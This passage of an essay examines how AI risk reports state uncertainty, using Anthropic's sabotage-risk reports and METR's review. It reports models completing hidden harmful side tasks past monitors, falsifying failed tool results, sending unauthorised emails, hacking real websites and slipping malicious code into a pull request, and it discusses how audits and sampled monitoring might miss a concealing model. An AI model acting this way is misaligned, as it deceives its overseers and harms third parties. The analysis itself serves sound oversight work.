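She could also include the assumption in the calculation. If she assigns a 10% chance that a misaligned model would recognise the audit, a misaligned model passes 28% of the time, and her credence after a pass is 6.5%. Flage and colleagues accept this approach where it works, but add that some of the background, such as the current understanding of the subject, will always remain outside the calculation.

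### Wider ranges for higher stakes

An analyst who distrusts her credence of 5% may prefer to report a range, such as 2% to 10%. Flage and colleagues say that this is harder than it sounds. She now has to choose two numbers on the same thin evidence, and either could be arbitrary. The range is also hard to interpret. It means that she is more confident in the claim than she would be of drawing one particular ball from an urn of 50, less confident than she would be with an urn of 10, and unwilling to be more precise. In their experience, people need a lot of training before they can think this way.

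They would use a range when the information comes as one. If two experts agree on the 5% and the 20% in Elena's example but can't agree on how likely the model is to recognise an audit, "between 5% and 20%" is exactly what they agree on.

Zanetti, who objected to precise weights on earthquake models, has a more elaborate proposal, adapted from work by the philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley. A person holds several nested probability ranges, with little confidence in the narrowest and more in each wider one. The confidence levels are only ranked, with labels such as "medium" or "high" instead of percentages, so nobody has to assign a probability to a probability.

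The importance of the decision determines which range she uses. For a minor decision she can rely on a judgement she holds with low confidence, but a serious one requires a judgement she holds with high confidence. She also needs a rule for acting on a range. Hill mentions a cautious one, which is to find the worst expected result of each choice within the range and pick the choice whose worst result is least bad. The table applies that rule to the same 5%, using invented ranges and the company's losses.

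| Confidence | Credence in a misaligned goal | Largest expected loss from release | Choice if withholding costs $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | $5 million | release |
| Medium | 2% to 10% | $10 million | withhold |
| High | 0.5% to 30% | $30 million | withhold |

Two testers with the same central credence of 5% could now lead a company to different decisions, which couldn't happen when only the mean counted. Zanetti applies the method to frequencies, such as the number of earthquakes a year, but Hill and Bradley designed it mainly for beliefs. The method therefore doesn't need a φ between 0 and 1, and it suits a single trained model better than Kaplan and Garrick's curve does.

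The ranges can also have gaps. In a recent seismic model of Italy, eleven rival models gave a weighted average of about 5.7 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 a year. The two models that the experts rated highest gave about 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti would show two separate clusters, because someone torn between those models doesn't think the truth is around 5.4. An AI company's panel might be split similarly, with half at 1% and half at 20%. Nobody on the panel would hold the average view of 10.5%, so the company would learn more from hearing about the split.

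But the cautious rule makes the decision depend heavily on the top of the range. The company withholds the model at high confidence because somebody wrote 30% instead of, say, 7%, and there is no more evidence for the 30% than there was for the 5%. "High confidence" also has no equivalent of Kaplan and Garrick's lottery basket to ensure that two people mean the same thing by it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has worked with this problem for years, ties its likelihood words to ranges of probability ("very likely" means 90% to 100%), but tells its authors not to interpret its separate confidence scale as a probability.

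### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tries to separate the strength of the evidence from the estimate itself. Its main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

How likely is a star on the next roll? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable answer. But you know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star only to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides definitely have no star, so a star is plausible to degree 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. (Belief in this sense is not a credence. A low Belief in a star doesn't mean a high Belief in a blank, because both can be low when little is known.)

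These ideas come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Lohn would describe an expert's view of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C / (C + N). An expert who gives the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know all she needs, while one who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] admits to knowing almost nothing, yet the probability is 0.25 in both cases.

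The same can be done for a 5% credence in a misaligned goal:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly studied model | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Barely studied model | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.98 | 0.1% | 98.1% | 5% |

This distinguishes research from guesswork, and it might also clarify some disputes. In one study, sceptics put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried group thought there was little evidence either way. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked either group for its Belief, so this is only a possibility.

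The probability in the last column depends on the rule used to calculate it. Dividing C by C + N amounts to assuming that the unseen evidence would resemble the evidence already seen. Another common rule splits the ignorance equally between yes and no, which gives 5/12 instead of 1/3 for the die and 49% instead of 5% for the barely studied model. When ignorance is that large, the choice of rule affects the probability far more than the evidence does, and it is hard to say in what sense the tester had a 5% credence.

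Combining two people's views raises a similar difficulty. Suppose two testers, working from independent evidence, each put 5% on a misaligned goal. If they assign the remaining 95% to ignorance, their combined Belief rises to 9.75%, because each has some evidence for the goal and neither has any against it. If they assign the 95% to there being no such goal, the standard rule lowers the combined figure to 0.28%. Lohn gives the example of two experts at 15% and 20%, whose combined Belief is 32% on the first reading and 4.2% on the second. A rival rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3%, with a plausibility of 32%.

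Lohn calls these varied outcomes an important shortcoming. The brief's practical advice doesn't depend on the formulas. It recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. Elena could answer both questions in a paragraph, and her answers would be useful even to someone who rejects evidence theory.

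### Satellites that look safer with worse data

Poor data alone can make an event whose outcome is already settled seem less likely. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) found a clear case among satellite operators, who have to decide whether to move a satellite out of the way of another object.

Unless somebody intervenes, two objects on fixed paths either will or won't collide. Operators have imperfect tracking data, so they draw a bell curve around their best estimate of how far apart the objects will pass. The probability of a collision is the area under the part of the curve where the distance is less than the objects' combined radius. The table uses the simplest version of the operators' formula and a combined radius of five metres.

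| Uncertainty in the position | Probability of collision if the best estimate is a miss by 25 metres | Probability if the best estimate is a direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 metres | 0.2% | 18% |
| 17.5 metres | 1.5% | 4% |
| 100 metres | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 800 metres | 0.002% | 0.002% |

As uncertainty grows, the probability in the middle column first rises and then falls, because the curve spreads so widely that little of it covers the small region where the objects touch. An operator could therefore make her satellite appear safer by throwing away data. Uncertainties of hundreds of metres are common, and at just 50 metres she will always be at least 99.5% confident of a miss, even if the two objects are heading straight for each other.

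A low alarm threshold doesn't solve this. A group at NASA treats any probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is 50 metres and 65% when it is 100 metres. Above about 170 metres, it catches none.

They trace the problem to the rule that probabilities add up to one. An operator has to assign to "no collision" whatever probability she doesn't assign to "collision", so she can't leave any of it unassigned. They prove that any method that follows this rule, when applied to a continuous quantity, will almost always give a high probability to some false claim. For example, if the true distance is 3.127 metres, the claim "the distance differs from 3.127 metres by more than a tiny amount" is false, yet any smooth probability curve makes it nearly certain.

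Nobody would ask about that claim, and a Bayesian can reply that the satellite figures may be accurate, since most close approaches do end in a miss. If about one in a thousand of the encounters rated at 0.1% ended in a collision, the probabilities would be right. Balch and colleagues instead judge a method by how often it would warn of a collision that was really coming, and a method whose probabilities are accurate on average can still fail to warn of any.

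The theorem doesn't apply directly to a misaligned goal, because a model either has one or doesn't. But ignorance can still produce a small credence. Suppose a tester thinks a model might have any one of 20 aims, including the one its developers intended, and has no idea which it has. If she treats them as equally likely, her credence that the model's aim is to make the tests pass by any means is 5%, and her credence that it has some unintended aim is 95%. A sensible tester would not stop at equal credences, but the 5% sounds reassuring only because it covers a single aim.

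The satellite work suggests a different second number, the share of misaligned models that the audit would miss. Elena started at 20%, and her audit would have caught four misaligned models in five. Farid could have reached his 5% by starting at 5.5% and running an audit that catches only one in ten. After a pass, his credence would be (0.055 × 0.9) / (0.055 × 0.9 + 0.945), or 5%. He and Elena would then report the same credence, even though his audit would miss 90% of misaligned models and hers 20%.

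The auditors' miss rate is a frequency, so Kaplan and Garrick's curve applies to it. Developers could estimate it by deliberately training some models to be misaligned and counting how many the auditors catch, though these models may be easier to catch than ones that became misaligned by accident.

Balch and colleagues recommend acting on the miss rate alone. An operator draws a region around each object that is large enough to meet her chosen standard, and moves the satellite whenever the regions overlap. When the data are poor, the regions are huge and overlap constantly, so the satellite uses a lot of fuel on false alarms. A company following this policy would withhold every model until an audit with a known miss rate had cleared it, however small the company's initial credence that the model was misaligned. It would catch more misaligned models but delay a great many harmless ones.

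### Whether probability is enough

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought none of these alternatives was necessary. Flage and colleagues report his view, which other statisticians share, that "probability is perfect" and the problem is how people measure it. On this view, an analyst who can't choose between 2% and 10% should work harder on measuring the probability instead of adopting another way to express uncertainty.

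Lindley did suggest a way to show how firm a probability is. An analyst could write 1/2 for a situation she knows little about and 100/200 for an ordinary coin, with larger numbers showing more evidence. In this notation, Carla's and David's beliefs about a training recipe would be 1/10 and 10/100. The notation works for them because the denominators count training runs, real or imagined. Elena has only one model and nothing comparable to count, so writing 50/1,000 instead of 1/20 would have no clear meaning.

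The alternatives also have trouble meeting this standard. Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgement, asked supporters of possibility theory, a relative of evidence theory, for an "operational definition" of their central quantity, a procedure that fixes what a given value means. Flage and colleagues think that evidence theory needs one too. Its founder, Glenn Shafer, compared having a Belief of 5% to having evidence as strong as the word of a witness who has a 5% chance of being reliable. This is a reasonable start, but it relies on an ordinary probability for its meaning.

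Cooke also noted that researchers in artificial intelligence took up such alternatives enthusiastically in the 1980s and then largely went back to Bayesian methods. Risk analysts seem to have been slower to adopt them. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review that began with about 370 candidate publications, found that probabilistic methods still predominate and that practical use of the alternatives is limited in many fields. Popularity proves little, though, since a tool may be unpopular only because few people have learned it, which is roughly Lohn's complaint.

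Lindley's position holds up well in Elena's case. Her 23% if the scoring rule was faulty, her 20% if the model recognised the audit and her audit's 20% miss rate are all ordinary probabilities, and a manager would learn more from them together than from a Belief or a confidence level. They can't express her suspicion that she has overlooked something altogether. She can set aside some probability for that, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their extra line for unlisted accidents, but the amount would be a guess, so "weak knowledge" may be the more honest description of that part.

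### Credences in public policy

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past events, as an insurer does, or from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does for an asteroid impact. Neither is available for extinction by AI, which leaves personal judgement. They thought that expressing this judgement as a number makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

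A good forecasting record doesn't help much, in their view, because it comes from questions of a different kind and because the usual scoring methods hardly penalize people who exaggerate small risks. Suppose a forecaster says 5% whenever the true chance is 0.1%. Under the most common method, which squares the error, this adds an average of 0.0024 points per question to her penalty. Saying 50% every time would add about 0.25, so she could overstate rare dangers fiftyfold for years and still have an excellent score.

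Their objection was to probabilities of extinction. A credence about one model's goal has somewhat better support, because auditors can practise on models that researchers have made misaligned and then find out whether they were right. But the objection still applies to the starting credence, which this practice can't provide. Elena's 20% before the audit was a judgement, and if she had started at 2%, the same audit would have left her at 0.4%.

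A company that won't state a credence still has to decide whether to release the model. If releasing a misaligned model would lose $100 million and not releasing it would lose $8 million, release makes sense only if the credence is below 8%, so a company that releases the model is acting as though it were. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this for a company that bears its own losses. They were more concerned about governments, which have to justify restrictions to people who may reasonably reject the estimate behind them, and they favoured policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

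A law that banned the release of any model with more than an 8% chance of a misaligned goal would be open to this objection, because a developer could report 5% and no inspector could prove it wrong. A law that required developers to publish their audits' miss rates would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could run the same audit on a new set of deliberately misaligned models and count how many it missed.

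## How published AI risk assessments state the uncertainty

Since 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published assessments of the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions and help cause a catastrophe. It states its conclusions in phrases such as "unlikely" and "very low". Some of these phrases describe rates, some describe credences, and some describe the company's confidence in its own judgement, and readers often have to work out which is meant.

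### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic (2025) tried the format on Claude Opus 4, assessing its "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with safety research might misreport its results and lead the company to trust a safeguard that doesn't work. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and "reasonably confident" in the assessment as a whole.

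"Moderately confident" expresses a credence about a fixed fact, whether Opus 4 had dangerous goals. If it meant 80%, Anthropic's credence that Opus 4 did have them would have been as high as 20%. The risk could still be very low, because a model with dangerous goals would also have to do serious damage without getting caught, and Anthropic thought Opus 4 was too unreliable for that. A reader who takes "very low risk" to mean "almost certainly no misaligned goal" could therefore badly misjudge what Anthropic believed.

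"Reasonably confident" is harder to interpret, because it expresses confidence in a judgement that is already about likelihood. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by naming the frequency their confidence was about, which Anthropic didn't do. It said it didn't understand the pathways to harm well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. It could have published the range of its staff's estimates instead, but that range would measure disagreement, as Froolow's did.

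An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the pilot report. According to Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues called the document a "risk report" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not trying to prove that it was below some limit.

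### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". Much of the argument concerns "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which would motivate the model consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions and could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic makes four claims of different kinds.

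| Anthropic's claim, shortened | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| 1. A model that Anthropic trains by its current practices is relatively unlikely to have such goals | A credence based on an unknown frequency, the share of such models that have them |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | A test result, so neither a credence nor a frequency |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | A credence about a fixed ability, which does the work of a frequency, the assessment's miss rate |
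| 4. Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | A mixture of a credence about its abilities and an unstated success rate per attempt |

The first three claims can be combined using Bayes' theorem. Claim 1 gives the starting credence, Claim 2 is the evidence, and Claim 3 determines how much that evidence should count. Claim 4 is about what would happen if the model tried to do harm anyway. Anthropic doesn't do the calculation, but it concludes that the chance of such goals in Opus 4.6 is "very low".

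For Claim 1, Anthropic relies partly on its earlier models, which people used widely without reporting signs of coherent misaligned goals. This record is weaker evidence than a count of failed pumps, because nobody has established that those models lacked such goals. Anthropic admits that a misaligned model might decide to do nothing noticeable for many months. To count the earlier models as successes, the company has to assume that they couldn't hide their goals either, which is Claim 3 applied to older models.

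The record also has to come from similar models, so it is right to give the argument less weight when successive models are not exchangeable. Anthropic says the argument wouldn't cover all its future models, because it depends on a predecessor with similar training and not much less ability. Two months later, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic gave the argument less weight because the jump in ability was larger than in earlier releases.

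Some measured frequencies support Claim 3. In one test, researchers told Opus 4.6 to carry out a harmful side task while appearing to work only on its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% when it could not reason in writing. If every failure meant getting caught, a model with an 18% success rate would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of making five independent attempts without being caught. But a model with a goal of its own could wait for easy opportunities, and Anthropic acknowledges that the test provides no strong evidence.

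The company has also tested its audits on models with known faults. An automated auditor working without human help found seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted through written instructions. If an analyst starts from a flat curve, this result gives an average miss rate of 33%, with 5th and 95th percentiles of about 14% and 56%. In other exercises, the auditors caught all three models that researchers had trained to commit sabotage, and found all four models in another misaligned group to be less well aligned than comparable models.

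None of these exercises measures the most important miss rate, the one for a model as capable as Opus 4.6 that is trying to conceal its goal. The researchers used weaker models, and they went to great lengths to make the fault hard to discover in only one major exercise, where human investigators still found it.

### "Frequency" as a requirement

The Anthropic report uses the word "frequency" differently from Kaplan and Garrick. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code, and rates how often the model would need to misbehave for each one to work. Deliberately poor work across a whole safety research programme is rated "high frequency, low complexity", while hidden flaws in code are rated "low frequency, high complexity". The ratings don't estimate how often Anthropic expects the model to misbehave.

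A plan that requires many harmful acts gives monitors many chances to catch it. Anthropic's automatic monitor checks at least 10% of the prompts that most of its staff send through its coding tool. If it recognised every harmful act it checked, a plan needing 50 independent acts would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping the sample, and one needing three would have a 73% chance. The calculation applies to acts that look suspicious individually, so it doesn't help much with deliberately poor work, which Anthropic says monitoring protects against only weakly.

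Anthropic assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare faults that appear only in particular situations, and says that its case against these is weaker than its case against a coherent misaligned goal. An analyst could describe such faults with an ordinary probability curve over a frequency, the share of high-stakes tasks in which the model misbehaves, but Anthropic gives no figure for that share.

### What METR accepted and disputed

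In March 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall rating and with Claims 1, 2 and 4, but rated Claim 3 "Uncertain". It graded the reasoning behind each claim separately. It found significant issues in the reasoning for Claim 3, and also in the reasoning for Claim 4 and the overall conclusion, both of which it agreed with.

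METR considers "very low" about right as a description of the risk, but finds the published argument for it incomplete. This separates the level of risk from the strength of the argument for that level, much as Flage and colleagues recommend. METR adds that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. That record is evidence mainly against a careless misaligned model, since a patient one would also have behaved well.

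Its main objection to Claim 3 was that Opus 4.6 may recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them. It had also seen some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, and suspected there was more. On Claim 4, it criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, in which none of 16 people thought better tools could turn the model into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. It also wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

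If a sound model would always pass the assessment, the dispute over Claim 3 can't raise the credence above the starting credence that Claim 1 justifies. With a starting credence of, say, 5%, the credence after a pass is 1% if the assessment misses one misaligned model in five, and still 5% if it misses them all. Anthropic and METR could therefore disagree about Claim 3 and still both call the chance very low, if both accept a small starting credence. But METR also thought the training changes since the previous model might be too large for the earlier record to be strongly reassuring. That doubt is about the starting credence itself, so the same limit doesn't apply to it.

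METR also complained that Anthropic never says roughly how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it is a serious one for anyone who wants to update a credence. For example, Anthropic observed Opus 4.6 falsifying the results of failed tools and sending unauthorised emails, and attributed this behaviour to eagerness to finish its tasks. How much these observations should raise the credence depends on how much more often a model with a dangerous goal would do such things than a model without one, and Anthropic needed to state what it expected before running the tests.

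### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic separately assessed how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It judged the combined risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which shows that "very low" covers a wide range of risk. Anthropic published later ratings in its risk reports and in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models.

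| Date | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | low |

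The summary of the system card first gave the June rating as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it to match the detailed section. A reader couldn't have told from the evidence which label was wrong, because neither has a published numerical boundary. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk.

Anthropic explained the August change when it released Fable 5.1. It now rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low", and wrote that this "reflects our increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The rating covers the risk that remains after allowing for the safeguards, so a credence that a particular model has a misaligned goal would be only one input to it.

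*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, identifies the main incident. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 and other models with their normal safeguards removed and had deliberately given them internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, a model took action against real targets. In the worst case, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and submitted it as a pull request (a proposed change) to somebody's open-source software. It then used a second account to make the change look approved.

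The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of Anthropic's own evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the models hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it searched its records after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

Three incidents in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, and ten in 122 is about one in 12, which is almost 4,000 times as high. The two rates don't contradict each other, because the safeguards, tasks and models differed and a search of old records may have missed some cases. But they show that the frequency of harmful acts "per test" depends heavily on which test an analyst chooses.

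### Two readings of "increased uncertainty"

Anthropic's explanation could mean that its curve over possible levels of risk widened, which raises the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. It could also mean that the company kept its old estimate but trusted it less, and chose a higher label as a margin of safety.

The August report's definition of risk supports the interpretation that the mean is higher. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), an outside summary, quotes the definition as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. An expectation is a mean, so greater uncertainty should affect the rating only if it changes the mean.

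Commentators on the report describe its rating as including something like a margin of safety. Thezvi writes that Anthropic's claims together support "very low", but that the company chose "low" out of caution. The security blogger also calls the change to "low" precautionary, and says Anthropic acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

The two readings are closer than they look. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly risk is one in 100,000 if Anthropic's arguments are sound and one in 1,000 if they contain a serious mistake. If the incidents reduce the company's confidence in its arguments from 99% to 95%, the mean risk rises from about 2 to about 6 in 100,000. The risk if the arguments are sound is still one in 100,000. The company could then truthfully report that its arguments support a "very low" risk and that the expected harm has risen.

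This seems the most natural interpretation of Anthropic's wording, but the company may have raised the label without any change in the mean. Nobody outside can check, because the labels have no numbers attached. The higher label could also be explained by the way the report adds together several sources of risk. One of them, deliberately engineered misalignment, is itself only "low", as thezvi notes. A total can't be lower than its largest part, so on a strict reading the total could never have been "very low".

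Anthropic sometimes states its uncertainty separately from the risk level. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) covered four kinds of catastrophe and rated new chemical and biological weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, the company reported lower confidence alongside one of its ratings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes it as "less confident" about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. The security blogger connects this lower confidence to the rating for automated research.

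These are two conventions, and a reader who sees only "low" can't tell which the company used. It may mean a well-supported estimate of low risk, or an estimate of very low risk that the company no longer trusts. Reporting the uncertainty beside the risk level avoids this ambiguity, and naming the question the uncertainty depends on is even more helpful. In August, for example, Anthropic hadn't yet read the transcripts of the UK institute's tests. It could have reported what its rating would be if they showed only reckless attempts to finish a task, and what it would be if they showed something worse.

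### The August formula

In the August report, Anthropic also came closer than before to the structure of a nuclear risk study. It divided naturally arising misalignment into three kinds and treated the risk from each as the product of its probability, the expected harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* lists the level, expressed in words, for each factor.

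| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | very low | no level given | somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some contexts | low, for expected harm as a whole | | low |

According to thezvi, Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, not of the model as a whole. Misalignment therefore has a frequency, which is the share of a model's computations that are misaligned. "Pervasive" and "limited to some contexts" describe high and low values of that share, while "known" and "unknown" describe what the company believes. These categories separate frequency from credence quite well, but the verbal ratings don't provide a curve for either.

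Stating misalignment as a share of all computations can still understate the danger, as thezvi points out in objecting to these categories. A model might be misaligned only in limited contexts, such as when it assigns a low probability to being tested or has a great deal to gain. Such misalignment would affect a small share of computations but nearly all of the ones that matter.

Another difficulty is that the factors share an unknown. Anthropic's most important claim in August is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to defeat the company's oversight deliberately. If that claim is false, several others fail with it. Suppose that analysts have 90% credence in it and make these estimates for unknown pervasive misalignment:

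| | If covert abilities are weak (90%) | If they are strong (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of such misalignment | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Share of harm not prevented | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Product | 0.01% | 4% | 0.41% |

Multiplying the first two averages gives 0.10%, about a quarter of the correct 0.41%. The 17% is the wrong figure to use because, if the model is misaligned, it can probably also hide the misalignment. Given misalignment, the chance that its covert abilities are strong rises from 10% to 85%, and the average share of harm not prevented rises from 17% to 69%.

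thezvi rejects Anthropic's claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit such harm for essentially this reason: if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, it has already gone undetected. Anthropic's formula can accommodate the point, but only if the company judges its safeguards on the assumption that the misalignment is there.

### Two proposals to adapt PRA

Wisakanto and colleagues want to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI more fully. Their method, described in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), starts from features of a system, such as its capabilities, and traces the pathways from those features to harm in society. To manage uncertainty, they break scenarios into smaller parts, give assessors common reference scales and record how assessors reached each estimate. Reference scales can help assessors mean the same thing by the same number,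 as Kaplan and Garrick's lottery basket does. But an assessor who places a hidden goal and a recurring software failure on the same likelihood scale still has to explain that the first likelihood is a credence and the second is a rate.

In December 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI published risk-modelling work that combines scenarios with numerical estimates. The goal is to produce statements such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in cyber damage a year". Each such statement gives one point on a level 1 risk curve. SaferAI applied the approach to criminals who use AI for cyberattacks, and used Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates for each step. Cyberattacks recur, so an analyst can define a yearly number of attempts and a success rate for each step, then draw a probability curve over each of these quantities. For a hidden goal, the analyst would first have to choose one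 of the frequencies discussed earlier, such as harmful acts per opportunity.

### One verbal judgement in numbers

Anthropic's view of Opus 4.6 in February can serve as an example. It held that the chance of a dangerous coherent goal was very low, and that rarer faults might exist in particular contexts. With illustrative numbers, a two-level version might read:

*We have a 1% credence that Opus 4.6 has a dangerous coherent goal. We started at 5%, and we think our assessment would miss one such model in five. If such a model would always recognise the assessment and behave well, our credence is still 5%. A model with such a goal would tamper with safety research in about 1% of the tasks that gave it a good opportunity (90% range: 0.1% to 10%). We have a further 30% credence in a fault limited to certain contexts, which would lead to tampering in about one such task in 100,000 (90% range: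 one in a million to one in 10,000).*

The 1% is a single credence about one finished model, so it has no range. The two ranges are for frequencies, and together they form a curve with two humps, with the remaining 69% of its weight at practically zero. If both ranges are lognormal, the mean is about one act of tampering in 3,600 opportunities, and 97% of that mean comes from the coherent goal. Anthropic could still call that risk very low, since most such acts would fail or do limited damage. Stating the estimate this way lets a reader dispute each number separately.

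For the numbers to be real, Anthropic would have to disclose much more than it has, starting with an agreed test for a dangerous coherent goal.

| Number | What Anthropic has published | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| 5% starting credence | No warning signs from earlier models, and arguments about its training | Which earlier models it counts, how closely it examined each, and how much the training changed |
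| One in five missed | Small exercises, mostly with weaker models | Results for many models of similar ability that researchers trained to hide a goal, including how many passed |
| Credence if the model recognises the assessment | Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about being tested about as often as its predecessor did | How much its behaviour changed when it suspected a test, and how often it might suspect one silently |
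| Tampering in 1% of opportunities | No estimate | A definition of an opportunity, and the rate at which deliberately misaligned models take one |
| One in 100,000 from rarer faults | The share of some internal use that its monitor samples | How many tasks it checked, how many harmful acts it found, and how many planted ones the monitor missed |

The rate for rarer faults is the easiest to estimate, because Anthropic already has the logs. To show with 95% confidence that this rate was below one in 100,000, the company would need a random sample of about 300,000 opportunities for harm with no harmful act, and a monitor that would have recognised one. Researchers can estimate the rate for a model with a coherent goal only from models they have made misaligned, which may not be typical.
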